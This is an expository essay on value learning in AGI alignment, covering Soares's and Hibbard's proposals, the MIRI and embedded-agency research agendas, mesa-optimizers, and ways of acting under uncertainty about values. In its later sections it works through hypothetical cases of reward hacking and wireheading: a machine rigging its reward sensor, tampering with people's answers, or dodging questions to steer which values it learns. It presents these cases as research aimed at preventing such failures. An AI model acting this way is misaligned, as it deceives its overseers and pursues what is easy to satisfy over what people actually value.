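# Value learning as a part of AGI alignment, and how it depends on decision theory and on ontological crises

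## What is the value learning problem?

Value learning is the task of building a machine that learns what people value and then acts on those values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes these as the two steps of the challenge. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Researchers took it up mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning a system at least roughly as capable as people across most tasks.

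Such a system is needed because a program does what its code specifies, regardless of what the programmer intended, so a machine with an incomplete goal pursues the incomplete goal. This is a nuisance in a weak program, but it could be a disaster in a machine much better than its makers at finding ways to reach a goal, because the machine would also find ways they never thought to rule out.

### An agent in three parts

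Much of the literature describes the machine as an idealised agent. In a typical account, from *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the system builds a causal model of the world from data, uses it to predict the probable outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action that leads to the best one. Such an agent has a world-model, which predicts the results of actions; a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better; and a decision rule, which uses the predictions and numbers to choose an action.

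The usual decision rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility: the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a medical machine must choose between two treatments. Its world-model gives treatment A a 90% chance of shrinking a tumour and a 10% chance of doing nothing, and gives treatment B a 50% chance of a complete cure and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Its utility function assigns 100 to a cure, 70 to a smaller tumour and 0 to no change. Then:

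- Expected utility of A = 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 63
- Expected utility of B = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The machine picks A. If we lower the number for a smaller tumour from 70 to 50 and change nothing else, A drops to 45, B stays at 50, and the machine picks B. Its medical knowledge and reasoning are the same as before. A machine with a perfect world-model and a perfect decision rule will maximize a bad utility function as well as a good one, so choosing the utility function is a separate problem.

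### Why nobody can write the utility function by hand

People want several things from a self-driving car, and each needs a weight against the others. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh remarked that anyone in the street, if asked what they want from such a car, would answer "collision avoidance". A car that never leaves the garage would avoid every collision, but the passenger also wants to arrive, at a reasonable hour and without feeling sick.

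In Soares's example, programmers want a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) to cure cancer. They ask it to discover a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The programmers have anticipated harm to the patient, but the goal still permits the machine to steal resources, kidnap people as test subjects, and cover the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. To rule these out, they would also have to specify property, consent and the worth of living things, each with its exceptions.

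A single goal from which the rest follows might make the list unnecessary. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He had already rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought laws were always ambiguous and worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. Instead, he wanted to give machines the emotion of love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their innate values, with positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness,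 because a machine that maximised the average might find that the deaths of unhappy people raised it. He offered a mother's love for each of her children as the model.

The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on a mailing list in 2003. He pointed out that vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy a recogniser of happy faces and voices as well as people do. Soares repeats the objection with cheap animatronic figures and explains it with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote in 2014 that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

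Soares applies this to three variables: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. The three have gone together throughout history, because nearly everything that looked like a happy human was a human, up to about two metres tall. The recogniser responds only to the number. To take illustrative figures, a machine with a fixed stock of 700 tonnes of material could make 10,000 smiling people weighing 70 kilograms each, or 700 million smiling one-gram figurines. The machine makes the figures as small as it can because every gram saved on one goes into another, and moral worth falls with size although the objective does not penalise moral worth. Soares compares this with a theorem of linear programming, which states that the maximum of an objective lies at a corner of the space of options. He offers the comparison as an intuition,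 not a proof, and it is most persuasive when the neglected variable competes for resources with the one the machine maximises.

Hibbard rejected the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but this never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The reply shows that an intelligent machine could tell a wife from a doll, but leaves open whether its utility function would assign them different values. If the function relies on a recogniser that was trained on outward signs and then frozen, it may well not. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard repudiated his earlier idea of hard-wired recognition and wanted the machine to keep relearning what humans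 and their emotions are.

Soares writes in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw, but Hibbard acknowledged a different one. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still called the claim about tiny smiling faces an error, though now a moot one. The flaw he conceded is arguably the more damaging of the two, because better recognition would deal with the mannequins but not with a machine that correctly recognises real satisfaction in real people whom it has altered to be easy to please.

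Soares argues that patching the goal, first by requiring real humans, then by forbidding drugs, then by forbidding electrodes in the brain, closes only one route to a high score at a time. The machine still maximises the same score, so it takes the easiest remaining route. The programmers cannot be confident that they have imagined every route. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, which the experimenters had not considered possible within the task.

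### Complex values and fragile values

Two claims about human values underlie the value learning problem. The complexity claim is that everything people care about cannot be derived from a simple starting point. The fragility claim is that leaving out a single dimension of human values could destroy nearly all the value of the result. Yudkowsky argued for the fragility claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), saying that a future not shaped by goals inherited from human morals in reliable detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He returned to the subject in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which Soares cites for both claims.

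The complexity of human values is enough on its own to prevent programmers from writing them out by hand. How much is lost if the list is nearly right depends on how fragile value is, and so on how its components combine. *On the fragility of values* gives a toy model with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, in which true utility is the lowest of the hundred scores. Suppose the programmers forget autonomy, and their machine produces a world that scores 90 on everything else and 0 on autonomy. That world is worth 90 by the machine's function but 0 by the true one. If true utility had been the average of the components, the same world would have scored 89.1, and the omission would have reduced its value by about 1%. Soares assumes the fragility thesis and acknowledges that he does not argue for it. The case for learning values holds without the thesis, but is less urgent.

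### From writing values to learning them

Nobody can write down a formal specification of human values, just as nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat. But engineers can build a system that learns to recognize cats from examples, and Soares proposes learning values in the same way. In what he calls inductive value learning, people label examples of outcomes as good or bad, and the system uses the labels to adjust how it rates outcomes it has not seen. A cat classifier only needs to identify cats correctly, but Soares says that a system with goals must both learn in detail what is valuable and "be motivated by this knowledge", since a machine could understand a value without adopting it.

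The value learning entry on LessWrong, an online forum, credits the idea to Dewey. His *Learning What to Value* (2011) replaced the agent's single utility function with a pool of candidates, each with a probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 21*, the machine in his account pursues goals it does not yet fully know, acts on its best current understanding of them, and has a motive to learn more about them. Soares's report followed in 2015. It was the last of six reports in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, set out its agenda. According to an update to MIRI's *New report*, a workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version in 2016.

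A system that learns values from examples can still learn the wrong ones. Yudkowsky, writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), describes programmers who show a value learner examples of happy, smiling people labeled as good. At first the system makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it has the technology, it fills the universe with molecular smiley faces, which also fit the examples. Soares likewise points out that hardly anyone would think to include an animatronic figure labeled "worthless", because its worthlessness seems too obvious to mention. A safe learner would have to notice which dimensions its examples don't cover and ask about the right ones first. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost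 interest.

Value learning still requires some specification by hand. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in a series on the subject, objected that "learn it from human behaviour" only looks like a short instruction. Somebody still has to specify what in the world counts as the human and what to do when the human is inconsistent, and errors there are as open to exploitation as errors in a hand-written goal. This objection seems right. Learning is then a gain only if it is easier to say how to learn values than to say what they are. With cats, it was plainly easier to specify how to learn the concept than to define it.

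### Learning everything, or learning one task

Proposals differ a good deal in how much the machine must learn. Ambitious value learning, as that post defines it, means learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, which an AI system can then maximise. Imitating people would at best match human performance, whereas a system with the right utility function could do better for people than they could do for themselves. The post presents this as an answer to what behaviour we should want from the machine, and so assumes unlimited computing power and data. It even allows placing a person in a simulated environment with false memories and watching what they do. Without those assumptions, a machine might act on its utility function before it had finished learning it, or apply the function in circumstances where it no longer holds. In the discussion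 below the post, its author called ambitious value learning difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

A utility function may also be unable to represent everything people value. Sotala gives the example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. Another of his examples comes from property law. American landowners traditionally owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change took little from landowners and made air travel possible, but nobody could have inferred that it was acceptable from the old preference alone, without the reasons behind it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a 2025 paper, calls this difficulty the value generalization problem. It argues that human values have a rational structure,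 which simple utility functions have obscured, and that a machine could therefore infer some values from others as well as from behaviour.

Narrow value learning means learning only what people want in one task. Soares does not use the term, but he draws a similar distinction between a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then awaiting instructions, and a goal whose content the operators themselves do not know, such as doing what they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. The narrow problem is much easier when the machine is weak. Software that books dental appointments can ignore the biosphere because it cannot affect it. A machine able to cure cancer by any route it can find could affect the biosphere, so it cannot safely ignore it. Soares holds that a superintelligent system would need detailed knowledge of what people value to carry out even simple tasks safely.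 As a machine becomes more capable, solving the narrow problem requires solving more of the ambitious one.

Learned values affect the world only through the agent's decision rule and its world-model. The decision rule has to compare what would happen under several actions, only one of which the agent will take. Decision theory, the study of which action is best given an agent's beliefs and values, contains rival accounts of how to make that comparison, so two agents with the same values and beliefs can act differently if they follow different accounts. The world-model matters because a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as the model describes them, in terms of the model's ontology (the kinds of things and states it contains). A high number for happy people guides action only while the model contains something that counts as a person. A capable machine will keep revising its model,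 and after a deep enough revision the values it learned may no longer refer to anything in the model.

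## Where does value learning sit among the other problems of alignment?

Alignment researchers have divided their field in several ways, each of which groups value learning with different problems. These divisions bear on whether one team can solve value learning while others work on the decision rule and the world-model.

### The MIRI agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the MIRI agenda that includes Soares's report on value learning. It describes three challenges in building an aligned system that is smarter than people. The system's makers must find a design that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and they must specify goals that are actually beneficial. Because early versions will contain mistakes, they also need a system that helps them correct it.

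Four of the agenda's six topics belong to the challenge of reliability:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how to score that world against a goal.
- Decision theory: in particular, how to reason about counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not in fact take.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about consequences that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. Someone may know exactly what machinery is inside a box and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of.
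- Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail.

The other two topics are error tolerance, which includes corrigibility (not resisting correction or shutdown), and value specification, which contains value learning.

Ontology identification, the task of finding inside a world-model the things that a goal refers to, falls under world-models. This makes sense because the problem arises even when nobody has to learn the goal. A programmer can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, and ask a machine to make as much of it as possible. But if the machine's world-model is a program that predicts what the machine will observe, somebody still has to find the atoms in the program.

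This classification is problematic because a value learner needs ontology identification too. Soares and Fallenstein call it brittle to have people label outcomes as good or bad in the terms of the machine's world-model, because the labels may stop applying when the model's ontology changes. If people label observations instead, such as camera images, the machine has to work out which things in the world the labels refer to. The agenda itself lists, under value specification, the problem of building world-models with several levels of description "in a manner amenable to ontology identification".

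Soares finds the same problem in a machine that learns by modelling its operator. Its programmers mark one part of the world-model as the operator and write rules for extracting preferences from it. At first the machine may model the operator as little more than a simple reward function. As it learns more, it comes to model the operator as a changeable creature made of cells, then of atoms, then of quantum fields, and the rules must still find the same person with the same preferences. So the machine has to keep track of the operator as well as the things the operator values.

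### Four branches of one puzzle

Five years later, two other MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), reorganized much the same problems in *Embedded Agency* around the single idea that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, a robot. Alexei is outside his game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself to play. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and can modify herself.

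The survey has four branches. Decision theory covers what it means for Emmy to compare her choice with choices she doesn't make, which is unclear because her own choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models covers how an agent can model a world larger than itself, and includes ontological crises, in which an agent finds that its goal is defined in an ontology that does not fit the world. Robust delegation covers how an agent can build a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing its original goals. Subsystem alignment covers how to stop an agent's parts from working against the whole.

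Value learning and corrigibility both fall under robust delegation, although the 2014 agenda had assigned them to different challenges. Demski and Garrabrant define both by the relation between a weaker agent and the stronger successor it makes. In value learning, the successor has to learn its maker's goals, and in corrigibility, the maker needs the successor to accept changes.

They warn that the branches are "not four separate problems", and their treatment of delegation supports this. They compare the successor's position with that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may be pursuing something that makes no sense in the adult's picture of the world. The adult can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. The mismatch between their pictures of the world adds to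 the ontological difficulty in the MIRI agenda, where the machine outgrows its own earlier model. A value learner's ontology may differ from that of the people it learns from even before it has revised anything.

Decision theory also matters to delegation because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it. In one of the survey's examples, a person notices that umbrellas go with rain and carries an umbrella to make it rain. A value learner makes the same mistake if it notices that smiles go with well-being and tries to produce smiles. To avoid this, the machine has to know what would happen if it intervened, which is a question about counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that this may look like passing the problem back to decision theory.

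### Specifying an objective and getting a machine to adopt it

The 2014 agenda mostly describes programmers who design a learning framework and connect it to the rule that selects actions. Modern systems come from training, which searches a very large space of possible programs for one that scores well. Drawing on a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, Demski and Garrabrant call this search process the base optimizer. Sometimes the program it finds also searches for ways to reach some objective, and they call that program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. For example, if training rewards getting pizza, the mesa-optimizer may pursue kneading dough and chopping ingredients for their own sake, because those activities led to pizza during training.

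A designer can then fail in two ways instead of one. The objective used in training may be wrong, or it may be right but the trained system may pursue something else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the common names for the tasks of preventing these failures, outer alignment for the first and inner alignment for the second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same division and calls the second failure a generalization problem.

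Value learning falls on both sides of this distinction. Soares had already required a machine to be motivated by what it learns, and he used evolution to illustrate the gap between learning and motivation. People who find out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Demski and Garrabrant use evolution as their example of a search that produced optimizers with aims of their own. The gap is the same, but training makes it harder to close, because a programmer who writes the machine by hand can inspect the connection between the learned values and the choice of actions, while someone who trains it can only select for behaviour that suggests the connection exists.

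More recent lists treat the two tasks as separate entries. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field's research agendas under 13 core problems taken from a 2023 list. It counts 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying values, 29 under goals that generalise wrongly outside training, and 6 under corrigibility. Neither decision theory nor ontology identification has an entry. The counts are a poor measure of effort, since one agenda can appear under several problems. The accompanying post, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), says the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". This method would tend to miss foundational theory.

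*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) divides the field by aim. Some researchers want systems that reliably do the tasks their developers intend. Others judge deployed systems by their effects on society. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing harmful goals beyond human control. Value learning comes mainly from this third group, which worries about how to capture human values in a machine's objective. The three aims can conflict. A language model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent, and people who fear an AI takeover may not want more competence without matching safeguards. Parts of the MIRI agenda could conflict for the same reason, because a better decision theory would also make a machine with the wrong objective more effective.

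### What each problem takes for granted

The way these problems are stated shows how they depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein want decision theory to provide a procedure that finds the best action "with respect to a given set of preferences". They also ask how to identify an ontology "given goals specified in some ontology and a world model". Soares introduces value learning with an idealised agent that already has a world-model and a decision rule.

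| Problem | What it asks | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Which available action is best? | A set of preferences, and a description of the world with the agent in it |
| Ontology identification | What in the world-model does the goal refer to? | A goal in some ontology, and a world-model |
| Value learning | How good is each possible outcome? | A world-model that predicts outcomes, a way to find the labelled things in it, and a rule that picks the best-rated action |
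| Adoption of the objective | Does the trained system pursue what its training rewarded? | An objective worth pursuing |
| Corrigibility | Does the machine accept correction? | Very little, since the machine's goals may be wrong |

Some of these dependences don't stop researchers from studying the problems separately. A decision theorist can leave the preferences unspecified and look for a procedure that works for any of them. Someone studying ontology identification can use diamond as the goal in place of human welfare. Value learning and ontology identification are harder to study separately because each depends on the other. The learner must locate the labelled things before it can work out what is good about them, while ontology identification starts from an already stated goal.

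### What one solution is worth without the others

Suppose again that a medical machine must choose between treatment A, with a 90% chance of shrinking a tumour, and treatment B, with a 50% chance of a cure. The correct utilities are 100 for a cure, 70 for a smaller tumour and 0 for no change, so A scores 63, B scores 50, and the machine should choose A. Now break one part at a time:

- With wrong values, the machine gives a smaller tumour only 50. A scores 45, B still scores 50, and the machine chooses B.
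- With a wrong decision rule, the machine rates each treatment by its best possible outcome. A scores 70, B scores 100, and the machine chooses B.
- With a failure of ontology identification, the machine has moved to a model of cells and molecules in which nothing matches "tumour" or "cure". Every outcome scores 0, the treatments tie, and the machine may choose B.

This decision rule is cruder than any that decision theorists worry about, but the example shows why testing may not reveal which part is at fault. Someone who sees the machine choose B learns that something is wrong, but repairing either of the two sound parts would not help.

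Neither a good decision rule nor ontology identification would make up for bad values. With ontology identification, a machine that fills the world with tiny smiling figurines would still recognise figurines, and keep making them, however much its understanding of physics changed. A reliable design gives its makers an architecture that, in Soares and Fallenstein's words, "can at least be aligned with some end goal", but this is worth having only if they can then supply a good goal.

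Even with the right values, a machine with a poor theory of counterfactuals could, according to Soares and Fallenstein, "systematically act in undesirable ways". Without ontology identification, correct values would last only as long as the world-model in which the machine learned them. A perfect utility function might therefore do little good by itself. The harm would depend on how the other parts failed, since a machine that became indifferent between all outcomes would be less alarming than one that efficiently pursued the wrong ones.

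*New year, new research agenda post* argues for solving value learning before anyone builds superintelligent AI. It assumes unlimited computing power and asks what a good value learner would compute. The machine would produce a huge variety of models that predict human behaviour, each including a claim about what the person values, then score the models and use the best of them to rate its plans. The post leaves open how to translate between ontologies, how the machine should plan with the values it has inferred, and whether it should plan in its own ontology or in the human-like models the values came from. Value learning can therefore be only partly separated from ontological crises and decision theory.

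Studying the problems separately still seems reasonable while researchers are working on idealised versions, because simpler problems are easier to think about and their failures are easier to trace. But it is a poor way to establish that a finished machine is safe. Suppose one team shows that its value learner works if ontology identification works, and another shows that its ontology identification works if the learned goal is right. Neither has shown that the two work together, because each team assumed what the other was supposed to prove.

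### Where to start

Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics by four criteria, three of which were that a topic be tractable, uncrowded, and focused. A tractable topic is concrete and open to immediate progress. They left out program verification, which they consider crucial, because many people already study it. A focused topic helps people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones.

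Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely delegate to machines. Computer vision does not meet this criterion, since a capable automated engineer could improve machine vision even if its own vision were poor. Error tolerance does, because nobody should trust a machine to remove its own incentive to deceive its programmers. Parts of the field have since taken a different approach. Arb Research lists a line of work, funded by most of the industry, on using existing models to align later ones.

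The agenda puts reliable design first, including decision theory, because it offers the most questions that researchers can work on now. This order reflects tractability and leaves open which problem matters most. Soares and Fallenstein also want the theory in place before AGI is built, and they use the history of chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves and works back from the end of the game. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description defines what a practical program is approximating, and without it there would be little reason to trust the program's shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein want a comparable account of good decisions.

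Soares ranks the problems differently when he considers what people need in the end. He writes that the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, while "it is value learning which could enable success". This argument depends on how much people intend to leave to the machine. *New year, new research agenda post* counts keeping humans in control among the tenable alternatives to solving value learning first. A machine that people could direct and correct might do a lot of good even if it understood their values incompletely. But if Soares is right that a powerful enough machine needs detailed knowledge of those values even for simple tasks, human control only postpones the need for value learning.

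Some people object that decision theory and logical uncertainty are general AI research, and that an alignment agenda should focus more on constraining machines or on value learning. Soares and Fallenstein grant that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems easier to build, but they reply that it would also make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design, because researchers could check a practical method against an ideal instead of relying on intuition. They add that ordinary research may never supply the theory. In their view, existing methods of reasoning about counterfactuals are flawed but may be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system, so a developer interested only in capability would not need to fix them.

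The point about ordinary research is the stronger part of the reply. Developers have since trained far more capable systems without a settled theory of counterfactuals, much as the agenda predicted. But this doesn't show that having the theory would make those systems easier to align. The agenda's own criterion for choosing what to focus on requires that claim to be true, yet the agenda supports it with little more than an analogy with chess.

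Demski and Garrabrant defend the work on other grounds. They worry that people have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, and that developers who still have those concepts when they build powerful systems will struggle to understand what they have made. They don't expect future machines to cause trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals", and they don't directly link most of the research problems to particular failures that a better theory would prevent. This makes their defence more modest and harder to test.

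## How can a machine act on values it is still learning?

A machine that learns people's values has to act before it has finished learning them. Even asking a question is an action, and the machine needs a way to judge whether asking is worthwhile. The usual approach treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, giving each candidate utility function a probability and averaging over them. But the average depends on how the candidates' scales compare, which utility theory does not determine. A machine that can affect its own evidence may also end up learning whichever values are easiest to satisfy.

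### Averaging over candidate utility functions

Dewey's agent keeps an interaction history, which is the record of everything it has done and observed. A rule fixed in advance gives each candidate in its pool a probability for every possible history. To rate an action, the agent goes through the complete histories that might follow, scores each one with every candidate, and averages the scores:

Value of an action = Σₕ P(h | action) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

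Here h is a complete history and U is a candidate. The agent uses the probabilities that the candidates would have at the end of h, not the ones they have now. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters. In its example, a drone must deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone considers the two equally likely and can find out which is true for a small penalty. If it rates deliveries by its current probabilities, both destinations are worth the same, so finding out looks like a waste. Finding out seems worth the penalty only if the drone rates each delivery by what it will believe afterwards.

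Bostrom's version scores possible worlds instead of histories, and it says what makes a candidate the right one. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, writes it as:

Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate i gives to world w. ν is the value criterion, the fixed standard by which the machine judges which utility function is right, so P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability that candidate i meets the standard if w is the actual world. Û(w) is the machine's best estimate of how good w is. In one of Bostrom's examples, the criterion is to realise the values he has described in an envelope. A machine that hasn't read the contents can still guess that he would not want people harmed, so it has a reason to be careful from the start. The criterion never changes, so philosophers dispute whether such a machine learns any final value. Petersen points out that somebody also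 has to write a criterion the machine can evaluate, and Bostrom concedes that the full calculation is wildly intractable.

For example, suppose a machine manages land for a town and does not know whether the residents care more about housing (U1) or wildlife (U2). It gives U1 a probability of 0.6 and U2 a probability of 0.4. It can drain a marsh to build houses (action A), turn the marsh into a nature reserve (action B), or ask the residents before choosing. They will answer reliably, but asking subtracts 1 from the utility of the outcome.

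| | Score by U1 (0.6) | Score by U2 (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drain the marsh | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B: make a reserve | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 7 |

The machine asks the residents which they prefer if it can. Otherwise, it makes the reserve, even though it thinks they probably prefer houses, because draining the marsh would be so bad if they don't.

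### Candidates without a common scale

Dividing every U2 score by ten gives a function that ranks all outcomes, and all gambles between outcomes, exactly as the old one did, so it describes the same preferences. But A now scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 and B scores 0.2, so a machine that cannot ask will drain the marsh. Multiplying the original U2 by any positive number below 0.6 leads to the same choice.

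The scale also affects how much utility the machine will give up for information. Asking now has an expected utility of 5.56, only 0.36 better than draining the marsh at once, whereas on the original scale it was 5 better than the best immediate action. If asking reduced utility by 2 instead of 1, the machine on the new scale would drain the marsh without asking. On the original scale it would ask as long as the reduction was below 6. Neither set of preferences determines which scale is correct. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley sees this as a general difficulty for utility functions whenever a system has several independent objectives that nobody can reduce to one another.

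An obvious remedy is to rescale each function so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. A then has an expected utility of 0.6 and B has 0.4. With only two options, this rule always follows the more probable candidate, even if the choice matters far more according to the other. The rule is also sensitive to options that nobody would take. Suppose a third option is to flood the existing houses, which scores −90 by U1 and 0 by U2. After rescaling over all three options, U1 gives B 0.9, because B is almost as good as A compared with the flood. B's expected utility rises to 0.94 while A's stays at 0.6, so the machine switches to B because of a plan it would never carry out.

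Another remedy is to treat the candidates as parties to a negotiation. In John Nash's standard solution, the parties maximise the product of their gains over what each would get if talks failed, so rescaling one party's utilities does not change the result. Suppose the machine cannot ask, both candidates score 0 if talks fail, and we give the likelier one more influence by raising each gain to the power of its candidate's probability. The bargain is then to drain the marsh with a probability of 12% and make a reserve otherwise, on either scale. This solves the scale problem, but it leaves the choice to a lottery, and somebody still has to decide what happens if talks fail.

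A machine might instead look for a better option. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model an agent that examines an action more closely to distinguish different ways of carrying it out. For example, "drain the marsh" might cover two plans. One drains only the dry edge and scores 11 by U1 and 6 by U2, while the other drains everything and scores 9 and −46. If the two are equally likely, their average scores are the original 10 and −20. But the machine can now choose to drain only the edge, which beats every other immediate action by both functions, so the scales no longer matter. London and Mohseni prove that an agent has some chance of finding such an option as long as its beliefs allow for one. The proof doesn't establish how large the chance is, and some dilemmas will remain however long the machine thinks.

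London and Mohseni also prove, more generally, that an agent should expect to gain by refining its favoured action before it acts, provided that refining causes no loss and the agent thinks the refined versions might differ in value. Refining lets the agent pick the best part of what a vague description covers, instead of getting the average of all of it. If each refinement does cause a loss and the expected gain shrinks each time, the agent should continue until the next gain is smaller than the loss. With expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a loss of 1 each time, it should refine three times.

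This gives a value learner a reason to think before acting, but it does not show that the machine's later valuations will be closer to what people want. The proof also assumes that the agent's current valuation of an action equals the valuation it expects, on average, to have after refining it. This assumption is reasonable for honest reflection, but not for a machine that can choose how its values will change.

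### Learning that the machine can steer

Suppose the land machine can alter the residents' replies before it reads them. The altered replies would make it certain of a third function, U3, by which leaving the marsh untouched scores 20. A poorly designed learning rule rates each plan by what the machine will believe at the end, so tampering is worth 20 and asking only 7. A rule that discounts evidence the machine produced keeps the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If an untouched marsh scores 0 by both U1 and U2, tampering is then worth 0, so the machine asks.

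Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that a machine can bias its learning without falsifying anything. In his example, a machine assigns equal probability to cakes being valuable and to deaths being valuable. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it cannot predict their answer, asking has an expected value of 2, because it will end up with either one valuable cake or three valuable deaths. The machine therefore asks, since the best it can do otherwise is cause three deaths, each with a 50% chance of being valuable, for an expected value of 1.5.

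But suppose the machine has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. It knows the answer, but its learning rule changes its values only when it hears the answer. If cakes were the easy option, the machine would try hard to get somebody to confirm that cakes are good.

Armstrong proposes a condition to prevent this, called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever action the machine considers, the probability it expects each candidate to have afterwards must equal that candidate's current probability. Asking an honest question satisfies the condition. The answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the machine thinks these equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. If the machine already knows the answer will be "cake", the condition requires it to value cakes already.

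The condition has a gap. Suppose the machine thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely to be the right value. It can produce three of whichever is easy or one of the other, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5, since it can produce three of something that has a 50% chance of being right. Now suppose it expects a reliable source to say that the right value is the hard one. Hearing this would reduce its expected utility to 1, so it avoids hearing it, even though the average probabilities of "cake" and "death" would not change. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the machine might learn, such as that cakes are easy. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to build such an agent, and that the stronger condition may be too strong to be useful.

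*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a more concrete safeguard for a machine that learns its utility function from a reward signal. In one of its examples, a chess machine can keep the game level, which is worth 0, or lose it. The machine assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which scores a loss as 1. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, so the machine should keep the game level. But it can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A loss earns that reward only under the mistaken function, so the machine becomes certain of that function and values the plan at 1.

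Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if two predictions agree. The first is how likely each reward is, based on the machine's model of the world, including its sensor. The second is how likely each reward ought to be, based on the machine's beliefs about the utility function. Rigging the sensor to report a reward of 1 makes that reward certain, but the machine's beliefs give it a chance of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the rigging. The designers don't need to list every way the machine might tamper with its sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that a machine limited in this way gains nothing by deceiving itself. In their simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a falsified sensor, while under most settings the rule left the value learner only honest sensors to choose from.

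The proof covers a machine that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that in a realistic system.

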